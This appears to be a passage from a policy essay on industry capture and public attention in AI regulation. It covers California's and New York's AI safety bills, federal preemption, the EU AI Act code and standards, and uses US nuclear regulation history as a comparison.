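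People object to data centres partly because of their effects on those who live nearby. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports growing concern about AI's environmental effects, and many people also worry about electricity bills. But Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of Americans oppose new data centres anywhere in the country, so the opposition is more than a preference for building them elsewhere.

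Politicians responded to public opposition to data centres. A July poll found that 56% of Pennsylvania's voters approved of their Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, but only 24% approved of his handling of data centres. In August he announced what he called the strictest guardrails in the nation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he and his Republican opponent each ran advertisements attacking the other's past support for data centres, and that politicians of both parties across the country had reversed their positions. New York and Texas paused permits for large data centres. Public attention is supposed to work this way under the argument, and these changes came before anyone had lost a seat in November.

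It is less clear which rules voters wanted. In Whittaker's survey, 65% supported pausing construction until AI regulations were ready. When ARI (2026), an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, asked people to choose between policies, 57% preferred clear rules on transparency, community input and electricity bills to a moratorium. Many people would apparently accept a pause but prefer other remedies.

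Campaigners would like to use this opposition to get rules for AI models. According to the AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), opposition to a local data centre fell from 57% to 38% when the question included safety guardrails. The institute campaigns for such guardrails, and a promise of cheaper electricity might have had the same effect. Still, the result suggests that some voters connect data centres with the AI that runs in them.

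### California's two bills

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, then a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047. The bill would have required companies that spent more than $100 million training an AI model to take reasonable care to prevent it from causing catastrophes, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage. They would also have needed a way to shut the model down and, from 2026, yearly outside audits.

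OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. They argued that it would drive away innovation and discourage companies from releasing models openly, and OpenAI said the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic asked for amendments instead. Wiener accepted many of them that August, dropping a proposed state agency and limiting the attorney general's power to seek penalties before a model had caused harm. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI remained opposed.

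The bill had famous supporters too, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Both houses of the legislature passed it easily. Both sides commissioned polls. The AI Policy Institute found clear majority support, while a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found more opposition than support. The polls described the bill differently, and most respondents knew nothing about it.

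Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest models although smaller ones could be just as dangerous. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, another bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It also covers only very large models, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so scope can't have been the decisive difference between the two bills. SB 53 requires much less of companies. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, but they have no general duty to prevent catastrophes. A July 2025 draft would have required outside audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement in September.

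Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Trade associations opposed it, and OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying if they had made equivalent federal or European commitments. The act does let the state accept some federal reporting standards in place of its own. It also preempts city and county rules on how these companies manage catastrophic risk.

The evidence that the veto of SB 1047 was capture is mixed. The companies clearly meant to stop the bill, and policy moved towards what they wanted. But several prominent academics and many founders of small companies also opposed it, and some of Newsom's allies in Congress urged him to veto it. Reasonable people disagreed about where the public interest lay. Newsom had also asked a group of experts to study the subject, and SB 53 drew on their report, which recommended an approach based largely on transparency. The removal of the audits is more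 suspicious, because it favoured the companies and attracted little notice. Even so, the public is probably better off with SB 53 than without it, which would make this weak capture at most.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act by large majorities in June 2025. Its sponsors were Alex Bores, whose congressional race later drew large sums of AI money, and state senator Andrew Gounardes. Trade groups called the bill unworkable, and the industry pressed Governor Kathy Hochul to veto or change it. In December, more than 150 parents wrote to Hochul asking her to sign it unchanged.

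New York's governor can sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it afterwards, and Hochul used this power to bring the act close to California's. The table compares the bills on three points where they clearly differ.

| | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53 | RAISE, as passed | RAISE, as agreed with Hochul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Preventing catastrophe** | Take reasonable care | Publish and follow a plan | Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Publish and follow a plan |
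| **Reporting incidents** | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| **Largest fine** | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The final version of New York's law cut the maximum fine for a first violation by 90%, to $1 million, which is 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year. The state kept its shorter reporting deadline and added an office to oversee the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the final version but repeated that they wanted a federal law.

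Hochul was about to seek re-election, so it is harder to explain the changes by saying that voters could no longer hold her accountable. A headline announcing that New York had passed an AI safety law would have been accurate for either version. Voters would have had to compare the two texts to learn that she had removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases. She also had a respectable reason to follow California, since companies can comply more easily with similar laws. But matching California meant adopting the result of an earlier compromise with the same industry.

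### The vote of 99 to 1

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's main tax and spending bill by one vote. One clause in the bill, which was about a thousand pages long, barred states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. Large technology companies supported the idea because they feared having to follow fifty sets of rules. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known about the clause and would have opposed the bill if she had. If a member of Congress could miss the clause, most voters had little chance of noticing it.

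The clause got much more publicity in the Senate. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, as did 17 Republican governors, child safety groups and musicians who wanted protection against imitations of their voices. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican leading the effort, rewrote the clause to tie it to federal broadband money. He then agreed with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws on children and artists. Her allies thought the exemptions were too weak, and she abandoned the deal. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

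That margin makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Cruz voted to remove the clause once it was clear that he had lost, and few other senators had any reason to defend it then and give an opponent material for an advertisement. There is also little sign that many voters were following the fight. Governors and attorneys general could make up for voters' lack of interest because they had access to senators and knew what the clause would do. They were defending their own powers, much as cities had when tobacco companies tried to move smoking rules to the states.

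The proposal was also unusually easy to attack because it removed state rules without replacing them with national ones. The tobacco companies had usually offered a weak rule in exchange, which let legislators say they had acted.

### Preemption by other routes

Supporters of preemption tried again in late 2025, seeking to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. That failed too. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes the order as banning state regulation, but a president cannot cancel a state law by himself.

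It also told Trump's advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt many state AI laws, but not those on child safety, data centres and some other subjects. The White House published its proposals for Congress in March 2026. Child safety and data centres are two of the AI issues voters care about most. If Congress followed this plan, a state could still protect children from chatbots but might lose its power to make OpenAI report a dangerous incident. Preemption would be easier to pass with these exceptions because the people most likely to object would have less reason to.

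In Whittaker's survey, 37% of voters supported eliminating state laws that slow innovation, among the lowest levels of support for any proposal. The memo also gives a figure of 15%, which is probably the share who strongly supported it. However, 76% agreed that the country needed national standards that protect against harm while keeping American leadership in AI. The industry would probably win more support for preemption by presenting it as a national standard.

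The industry's super PAC was still campaigning for a single national law in the autumn of 2026. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, so any such law will need their votes as well as Trump's signature. Democrats may agree to override the states in exchange for strong federal rules. As with smoking, the test is whether those rules are stricter than the state rules they replace.

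### A code written in Europe

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets duties for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and power chatbots. It leaves much of the detail to a code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a simpler way to show that they comply with the act.

Independent experts drafted the code between the autumn of 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about a thousand participants. Companies that build the models also had their own workshops with the drafters, which campaign groups criticised as privileged access. According to a report that Birhane and colleagues cite, each stage weakened the code until protections for human rights were optional. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the act protested in the spring of 2025. They were a much smaller group than the one that opposed the American moratorium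 a few months later.

The companies did not get everything they wanted. Under the final code, developers of the most advanced models are expected to assess serious risks, such as help with biological weapons and loss of human control, and in many cases to bring in outside evaluators. This goes beyond SB 53. Meta refused to sign, saying the code went further than the act, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security. So the drafters, who were experts with their own views on AI risk and a law to put into effect, kept some demanding rules even though few voters followed the process. The critics have a better case on human rights, which had less support among the companies and fewer defenders in the drafting process.

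### Technical standards and a two-year wait

The act relies on technical standards for AI used in areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices. It requires, for example, that these systems be accurate and that people be able to oversee them. Committees in two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, work out what such requirements mean in practice, and the law presumes that a company following their standards complies with the matching parts of the act. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, found in 2025 that just over half the members of the main AI committee came from companies or consultancies.

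The committee meets nearly every condition for quiet politics. Company engineers often know the most about how AI systems work, so a standard written without them might be useless. But taking part requires years of meetings, and consumer groups can rarely spare anyone to attend. The discussions are also very hard for outsiders to follow.

The standards for complying with the EU's AI Act were late. In July 2025 more than forty European chief executives, including those of Airbus and the AI company Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the act. The Commission refused at first but proposed a delay that November as part of the Digital Omnibus, which would also have loosened the GDPR. It argued that companies could not be expected to comply before the standards were ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone most duties for high-risk systems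 from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

There is no good evidence that companies slowed the standards on purpose. Writing them was difficult, and the original timetable was probably unrealistic. But companies do much of the work and benefit from the delay, so they have little reason to hurry.

The same agreement would also outlaw AI systems that produce sexualised pictures of real people without their consent. In January 2026 users of xAI's chatbot Grok had made such pictures of women and children, and the scandal was news across Europe. Voters could see that the EU had responded to Grok, but only those with an unusual interest would have found out that the same package gave employers another sixteen months before the rules on hiring software applied.

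Ministers had resisted loosening the GDPR, which had gained defenders over the years. The duties for high-risk AI had few such defenders because they had not yet taken effect.

### The White House accord

In September 2026 the American government chose a voluntary approach. Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on the 29th of that month. (The name covers more than it seems to. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that an executive order of the same day told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence".)

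Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports the first deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

SB 1047 would have required outside audits, but SB 53 dropped that requirement, so the accord promises audits that California's law does not require. The idea is also popular in principle, with 86% of adults supporting independent safety standards even if they slowed development, according to Quinnipiac figures reported by EconoTimes. But a company can leave a voluntary agreement, and a company that pays its own auditor may prefer a lenient one. An audit's value depends on what the auditor may inspect, who reads the findings and what happens after a bad one, and those terms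 will get far less coverage than a signing with the president.

The auditors have not yet started, so it is too early to call the accord capture. Audits may give the companies a reason to fix problems that their commercial teams would rather ignore. An early test will be whether the minimum standards require anything the companies were not already doing.

### Looking for capture in AI policy

Researchers have begun to study industry influence on AI rules directly. The most careful of these studies is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* by Wei, Ezell and colleagues. In January and February 2024 they interviewed 17 policy experts, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. None of the experts then worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The researchers showed each expert a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most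 for AI.

Fifteen of the 17 named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which questions policymakers discuss. Thirteen named advocacy, ten named influence over academic research, and nine named the management of information that reaches officials. Most worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none, and fewer feared strict rules that shut out competitors.

These numbers count experts who mentioned a channel, so they don't measure how well it works. The list may also have prompted some answers. The interviews took place before any of the decisions described above, except the early compromises on the EU's act. Wei and colleagues warn against saying that AI policy in the United States was captured at that point, and they report that most of the experts did not think it was. One reason for caution is that the experts named 14 goals for AI regulation. Almost all mentioned preventing harm,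 but they agreed on little else, and nobody can say that a rule departs from the public interest without an account of what that interest is.

Birhane and colleagues reach a more alarming conclusion. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 news articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances, or about two and a half per article. The most common were attempts to shape public debate, and violations or disputed interpretations of existing law. The most common arguments were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires a lighter approach.

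The list is useful for recognising tactics, but a company can break copyright law without capturing a regulator, and an executive's claim that regulation stifles innovation, right or wrong, may not change any rule. The paper says it does not try to quantify how far capture occurs, although it urges the public to treat capture as an emergency. News articles are also a poor sample for measuring capture, since they cover what reporters noticed.

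Metcalf's *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025) argues that safety rules for AI are especially open to capture and that powerful companies could use them to enrich themselves unjustly. The argument is conceptual, and the paper contains no new data on influence. Most of the experts in 2024 worried about the opposite danger. The state laws so far give Metcalf's argument limited support. SB 53 puts its main duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so a small rival has less to comply with than OpenAI. A licence that every developer needed would be much more worrying in this respect.

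The newest study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), examines 2,664 substantial written comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI, using language models to extract the evidence that each comment cited. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence overall than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. This is the opposite of what one would expect if companies controlled regulators by flooding them with technical material.

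This is some evidence against one route to capture, but the result is narrower than it may seem. Tran and colleagues recognise this when they say that comments alone do not appear to be the means of capture. A company can explain its views in a meeting, as the banks did hundreds of times on the Volcker rule. A short comment with one usable definition may influence an agency more than a long one with fifty citations. The study also excluded more than 10,000 comments that lacked an attachment of at least two pages. Individuals had sent about 80% of these, so the study provides little evidence about whether the general public was heard.

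None of these studies compares what companies asked for with what the final rules said, which is the main reason why counting attempts at influence cannot show capture. Suppose an industry lobbies forty times against a well-publicised bill and loses, but also asks once, in private, for an exemption in a technical standard and gets it. The count is 40 where the industry failed and 1 where it may have captured the rule. Companies may even lobby most where they meet the most resistance, so a high count could be a sign of strong opposition.

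A record of lobbying can show what a company intended and did, but that is only part of Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. To show that lobbying changed New York's RAISE Act, a critic would have to find out who first proposed replacing its text with California's, which officials agreed and why, and whether Hochul would have made the same changes without the industry's requests.

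## Whether attention produces good rules

Most of the cases so far concern whether companies got the rules they wanted. But a rule that no company shaped can still be bad if it guards against the wrong danger or costs far more than it saves. The sixth step of the argument is that attentive voters get better rules, and nuclear power in the United States is a hard test of it. The public paid close attention, the industry lost many fights, and utilities stopped ordering reactors. People still disagree about whether the rules were good.

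### An agency with two jobs

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to promote it and to keep it safe. The two aims soon conflicted. In 1956 the AEC's safety advisers said they had too little information to conclude that Fermi 1, a reactor planned near Detroit, could run safely. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) reports that the AEC withheld their report from Congress's atomic energy committee and from the governor of Michigan. The AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, attended the groundbreaking while the application was still under review, and the AEC later granted the permit. Some of the fuel eventually melted, though no radiation escaped, according to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026).

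*Uranium Triangle* (2022) describes the utilities, the AEC and the congressional committee as a closed group that ran nuclear policy until campaigners and ambitious politicians broke it open in the 1970s. Wilson expected client politics to end in roughly this way.

The most damaging episode began in late 1970, when the AEC was testing emergency cooling, the system that floods a reactor with water if its normal supply fails. In a small model, about 90% of the emergency water ran out through the same break that had drained the model. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result was far from conclusive. But the AEC tried to keep it from the public and even from the congressional committee, as its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), admits in an official history. The AEC was under pressure to license plants faster, and it was asking President Nixon to support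 a new type of reactor, to which it had been diverting money from safety research.

Public hearings on emergency cooling took 135 days and exposed disagreement among the AEC's own experts. The final rule made only small changes to the interim one, though the NRC considers them important.

In October 1974 President Ford signed a law that split up the Atomic Energy Commission, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety the following January (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, in *Atomic Fission*). Critics had compared the old arrangement to a fox guarding a henhouse, but Nixon had asked for a separate agency partly to speed up licensing after the Arab oil embargo. The reform appealed both to people who wanted stricter regulation and to people who wanted more reactors, and public distrust was only one of its causes.

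### What Three Mile Island changed

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The control panel was confusing, and the operators cut the emergency cooling to a trickle although it had started correctly. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and of the 66 million curies of radioactive iodine in the reactor, fewer than 20 curies escaped. Studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer attributable to the accident.

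The accident showed that a small fault, if operators misread it, could be as dangerous as the large pipe breaks that regulators had mostly worried about. Similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together. The NRC responded with stricter training and licensing for operators, at least two resident inspectors at every plant, and a new office to review data from working reactors. These measures dealt with the actual causes of the accident, so the sixth step held in this case.

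Another new rule, which required every plant to have a plan for evacuating people within ten miles, worked less well. Evacuation plans are sensible, but the NRC could not force states to help write them, so the rule gave a state something close to a veto over a plant that the federal government was prepared to license. New York refused to take part in planning for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, which the utility finished at a cost of about $6 billion but never ran commercially.

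Operators complained about the rest of the regime too. The NRC issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. In a 1981 survey, operators said that the stream of new orders distracted them from running their plants safely. New plants also took much longer to build. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, the first reactor took six years to go from construction permit to operating licence, while the second took about 13 years, from 1974 to 1987.

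### Why construction stopped

Orders for new American reactors collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island, so it was not the cause. They fell from about 40 in 1973 to a handful in 1975, and the last came in 1978, the year before the accident. Utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered from 1974 on.

Slower growth in demand explains a lot of this. Electricity use had been growing by roughly 7% a year, enough to double about every ten years. After the 1973 oil crisis, growth fell to about 3% a year, enough to add only a third in ten years. Utilities had ordered plants to meet demand that never came. They also cancelled coal plants, which nuclear rules cannot explain.

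Regulation had nevertheless been adding to costs since well before 1979. In 1971, a court ordered the AEC to review the environmental effects of each plant properly, which delayed many licences. It is hard to say how much of the total cost was due to regulation, because the cost of a delay also depends on interest rates. Suppose a utility has borrowed $1 billion for a half-built reactor, and a new rule delays it by two years. The delay costs about $103 million at 5% interest, but about $254 million at 12%. A study by the NRRI (1980), a research institute for utility regulators, already treated inflation, interest rates and safety requirements together as sources of rising costs.

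*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) is the fullest study of construction costs. MIT's *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S* reports that it covers fifty years of data and that safety rules account for only some of the cost overruns. Later plants built to an existing design cost more than the first. According to the abstract published by the IAEE, an association of energy economists, containment buildings more than doubled in cost between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules, and workers on recent projects were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected. Some of that lost productivity could be due to regulation, if crews were waiting for inspections or redoing work after a rule changed.

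The argument has also become oddly political. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* observes that among progressives, supporters of nuclear power now tend to deny that regulation made it much more expensive, while opponents say that it did. The institute itself is pro-nuclear and blames regulation. On the evidence here, weak demand and expensive borrowing probably explain most of the fall in orders, while regulation explains more of the cost of the plants that utilities finished.

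### Availability cascades

Some of the regulation may have been a response to exaggerated fears. In a 1999 law review article, the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave an influential account of how this can happen. People tend to judge how likely a danger is by how easily they can think of an example. News coverage supplies examples, so the danger seems more likely, people talk about it more, and reporters cover it more. Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade. People who know little take other people's worry as evidence, while people with doubts keep quiet to avoid seeming callous. Politicians then come under pressure to act on a risk that may be small. Kuran and Sunstein wanted expert review and cost-benefit analysis to partly protect officials from this pressure.

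The theory plausibly explains how fear of nuclear power spread. In May 1986, just after the Chernobyl disaster, 78% of Americans in one poll opposed building more nuclear plants, although the Soviet reactor had a completely different design and no containment building. But true beliefs can spread in the same way. Many people probably learned that smoking causes cancer by hearing it repeated. To find out whether a particular fear was exaggerated, one has to look at the danger itself. The table does this for some of the main nuclear controversies, using the NRC's history.

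| What people feared | What the evidence showed | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency cooling might fail | Tests had raised real doubts, which the AEC hid | Limits on heat in reactors |
| Nuclear waste might leak from a Kansas salt mine | The critics were right about the site | The AEC gave up the plan |
| Warm water from plants would kill fish | A real problem, which some press coverage exaggerated | Most new inland plants got cooling systems |
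| Routine radiation would cause up to 32,000 cancers a year | Most specialists thought the risk far smaller | The AEC proposed limits about 100 times stricter |
| A hydrogen bubble might explode at Three Mile Island | There was too little oxygen for an explosion | The alarm ended within days |

The NRC has some interest in making its critics look alarmist, so its own history is more credible where it supports them, as it does on the first two issues. On radiation, most plants were already releasing less than 3% of the permitted amount in liquids and less than 1% in gases, so although the hundredfold cut sounds like an expensive overreaction, the new limits were probably close to existing practice for many of them.

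Public pressure also made some critics better informed. According to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*, activists had to learn a plant's specific faults and the relevant law to oppose it credibly. Kuran and Sunstein's remedy, giving experts more of the decision, would have worked badly at the AEC because the agency was hiding the experts' findings.

### Strict about the wrong things

By the 1990s the complaint about the NRC had changed. In 1994 consultants hired by the utilities reported that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required, and that 41% of the plant employees surveyed reported retribution for refusing. The NRC's own inspector general agreed that inspectors lacked a clear idea of how to focus on what mattered most for safety.

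A controversy over the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut, which had been refuelling in ways its licence did not allow, put the Nuclear Regulatory Commission under pressure to be tougher. It responded by enforcing every requirement strictly, and the inspector general criticised it for spending more effort on trivial violations. In the same year, congressional auditors complained that it was tolerating worsening performance at some plants. The easiest way for an agency to look tough is to count violations, whether or not they matter.

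In 1998 a senator, Pete Domenici, threatened to cut the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget by a third unless it changed. After consulting the industry and testing a new oversight system at eight reactors, the NRC introduced the system in 2000. It grades each problem by its importance for safety. Both the industry and a former head of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a longstanding critic, praised it. Very few voters had asked for this rule, but it was a good one, which counts against the view that rules made without publicity must favour the industry.

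Since 2024 the government has gone much further. The ADVANCE Act, which passed that year with overwhelming support from both parties, required the NRC to change its mission so that it would not limit nuclear power unnecessarily. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's rules within 18 months, and he later fired one of its commissioners. Geiger (2026), in *The transformation of the NRC*, writes that the agency changed more in 2025 than in any comparable period of the previous four decades.

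Several changes followed in 2026:

- In April the NRC revised its oversight system so that inspectors will record fewer minor problems. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) quotes the agency on moving resources "from oversight to licensing".
- In May a rule took effect that gives the agency more freedom in how it holds compulsory licensing hearings (NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026)).
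- In July it proposed, among much else, emergency planning zones tailored to each plant's design, according to a press release from the NRC.

Loosening the rules is not necessarily capture. Both parties wanted more nuclear power, and smaller reactors may well need smaller evacuation zones. But the industry gains from all of these changes, and few voters will follow them. Recording fewer minor problems may save inspectors' time, but the problem before 1979 was that nobody connected a series of apparently minor malfunctions. Longstreth and colleagues, who want more reactors, warn that too much restructuring could slow the agency and damage public trust in nuclear power. The NRC Office of the Inspector General lists reforming while preserving "regulatory integrity" as the agency's first challenge.

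### Will good AI rules come without a campaign?

People who want rules for AI disagree about whether to seek publicity. In 2023 Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI risk, argued that many predictions of disaster relied on an "assumption of an inattentive humanity". He thought recent events, such as President Biden's executive order on AI and an international summit in Britain, had refuted it. Because AI would improve visibly over years, he expected people to become worried and governments to regulate with or without a push from campaigners. He feared hasty, badly informed rules more than having none. His example was a 1998 American copyright law that banned breaking digital locks even where the copying itself was legal.

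Barnett was right that people would notice, since most Americans now say the government has done too little about AI. His next premise, that substantial regulation will follow by default, has held up less well. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and Congress has passed no general law on AI safety. California and New York did pass laws, but only after determined sponsors and campaigners pushed for them, so they don't show what would have happened without that pressure. There is still time, however, since Barnett gave the United States until 2035 to have sensible rules for detecting deception by the most powerful models, and put the chance at 60–90%.

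His fear of hasty rules also depends on that premise. So far, AI bills have mostly lost requirements on their way into law, which is the opposite problem. A disaster could quickly reverse this, and legislators would then probably turn to whatever proposal was ready.

### The case for keeping quiet

In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht makes a more developed case against publicity. He argues that once an AI issue becomes prominent, politicians tie it to whatever already angers their voters, such as the economy, big technology companies or Trump. Support for a policy then rises and falls with those grievances and has little to do with its merits. He thinks this is acceptable when the aim is to block something, as in the Senate's vote against a ban on state AI laws, or to win something that needs mass support, such as large-scale redistribution. But he thinks safety rules for advanced AI must be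 precise, because a slightly wrong rule could do more harm than good, and are therefore best made by compromise, out of the public eye.

Leicht's claim about grievances has good support. AI became an issue in the 2026 elections largely because of electricity bills and the cost of living. In the case of nuclear power, fear of fallout from weapons tests and anger about the Vietnam War similarly made people distrust the Atomic Energy Commission. After hearing a radiation expert debate a critic of the agency, one student said the expert "sounds good, but we can't believe him", because he worked for the government.

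Rules made under public attention can still be precise. European anger about American spying in 2013 rescued a detailed data protection law that barely dealt with spying. After Three Mile Island, public fear led to better training for reactor operators. In both cases, specialists had a draft or an agency ready. Leicht himself recommends preparing policies before an issue becomes prominent, which suggests that preparation matters more than avoiding public attention.

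His main example of imprecision is a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for a moratorium on data centres, which he calls incoherent. Yudkowsky's April 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* gives a more encouraging account of what appears to be the same proposal. Yudkowsky told the proposal's supporters that a national ban would be useless against a superintelligence built abroad, and they later added a limit on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules. He doesn't know whether his advice was the reason, but the politicians had fixed at least one technical flaw in a popular bill.

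Leicht's remaining premise is that quiet bargaining produces good rules. The NRC's oversight system of 2000 supports him. The Dutch takeover code, the European committees on AI standards and the rewriting of New York's RAISE Act are less encouraging. Quiet bargaining seems to work when someone involved has the knowledge and power to resist the industry, as the drafters of Europe's AI code did on catastrophic risks.

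Companies also need a reason to compromise. Leicht argues that if they refuse, their opponents will rouse the public, which would bring worse rules later. But this threat works only if some campaigners can and will carry it out. California's privacy law passed because technology companies feared a ballot measure more than they disliked the bill. If every advocate of AI safety took Leicht's advice, companies would have much less to fear, so his strategy depends on other people not following it.

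He anticipates the objection that this is undemocratic. He replies that elected representatives may try to solve a problem during their term, and voters can then judge the record. This is a reasonable view of representative government, but it requires a record that voters can understand, and the rewriting of the RAISE Act did not give them one.

### Is AI like tobacco?

Campaigners often cite tobacco as proof that only public pressure beats a powerful industry. Leicht says AI is different because supporters of regulation are well funded, have good ideas and can already talk to reasonable policymakers.

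He is right about the money, and may have understated it, since groups that wanted tighter control of AI outspent the industry's side in the 2026 midterms. AI also differs from indoor smoking in ways he doesn't mention. It has large benefits, some AI companies ask for regulation, and experts disagree about which rules would work, whereas everyone knew what an indoor smoking ban would do.

But money did not protect the tobacco campaigners from bad deals made in private. In California, legislators diverted some of the campaigners' cigarette-tax income while the health charities bargained quietly. Leicht shows that advocates of AI regulation have more resources than tobacco's opponents had, but not that they can do without publicity.

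### Access and pressure

Companies also have far more private access to officials, so if rules are made in private, officials will hear mostly from them. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by the head of an AI safety think tank, cites a count of 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023. Industry had 84 of them, including ten with Google, while civil society had 12 and academics had one.

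This is a serious problem for Leicht, though meetings do not prove influence, as Gensler's record as a financial regulator shows. The essay, however, mainly urges campaigners to hold many more private conversations with officials, most of whom, the writer believes, have never seriously discussed catastrophic risk. It treats public pressure as a separate approach and does not say which is better.

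Kuperman (2026), in *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, argues that politicians will not adopt ambitious AI rules unless their seats are at risk. He points out that majorities of Americans have favoured legal marijuana since 2013, and more have opposed the Cuba embargo than supported it since 1999, yet Congress has neither legalised marijuana nor lifted the embargo. Regulators also did not ban the main remaining type of asbestos until 2024.

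Like the gun debate, these examples show that popularity is not enough. But asbestos suggests that officials sometimes act without electoral pressure, since Congress gave regulators the power to ban it in 2016 although hardly anyone was going to vote on the issue. Yudkowsky, who wants an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, says politicians have sometimes turned out more sensible than he expected. Alfour (2026) reports in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that his group, ControlAI, briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little over a year and that 112 of them backed its campaign for binding rules. However, a politician risks much less by signing a statement than by voting against a powerful industry, and pressure may matter most when it is time to vote.

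Some of this disagreement comes from different views of how dangerous AI is. According to the essay on political will, if the chance of an AI takeover is about one in two, the risk of doing nothing far outweighs the risk of getting stuck with a flawed rule. A clumsy law that cut the danger by a tenth would lower the risk by 5 percentage points for someone who puts it at 50%, but by only 0.1 points for someone who puts it at 1%, at the same economic cost. This argument assumes that the law does reduce the danger. If Leicht is right that a slightly wrong rule can make things worse, someone who thinks the danger is enormous has even more reason to get the details right.

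Campaigners who want publicity disagree about what to publicise. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that talk of extinction can persuade legislators but is the wrong way to rouse the public, who respond better to concerns closer to their own lives. *Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?* adds that a populist movement is coming anyway, so advocates should work with it. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* replies that it is dishonest to lead with jobs or water use when one's real worry is extinction, and that people notice.

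There is also a practical objection, that voters alarmed by one danger may be satisfied by a law that deals only with that danger. For example, the White House's plan to override state AI laws exempts child safety and data centres, so a campaign built on those two issues could get everything it asked for from it.
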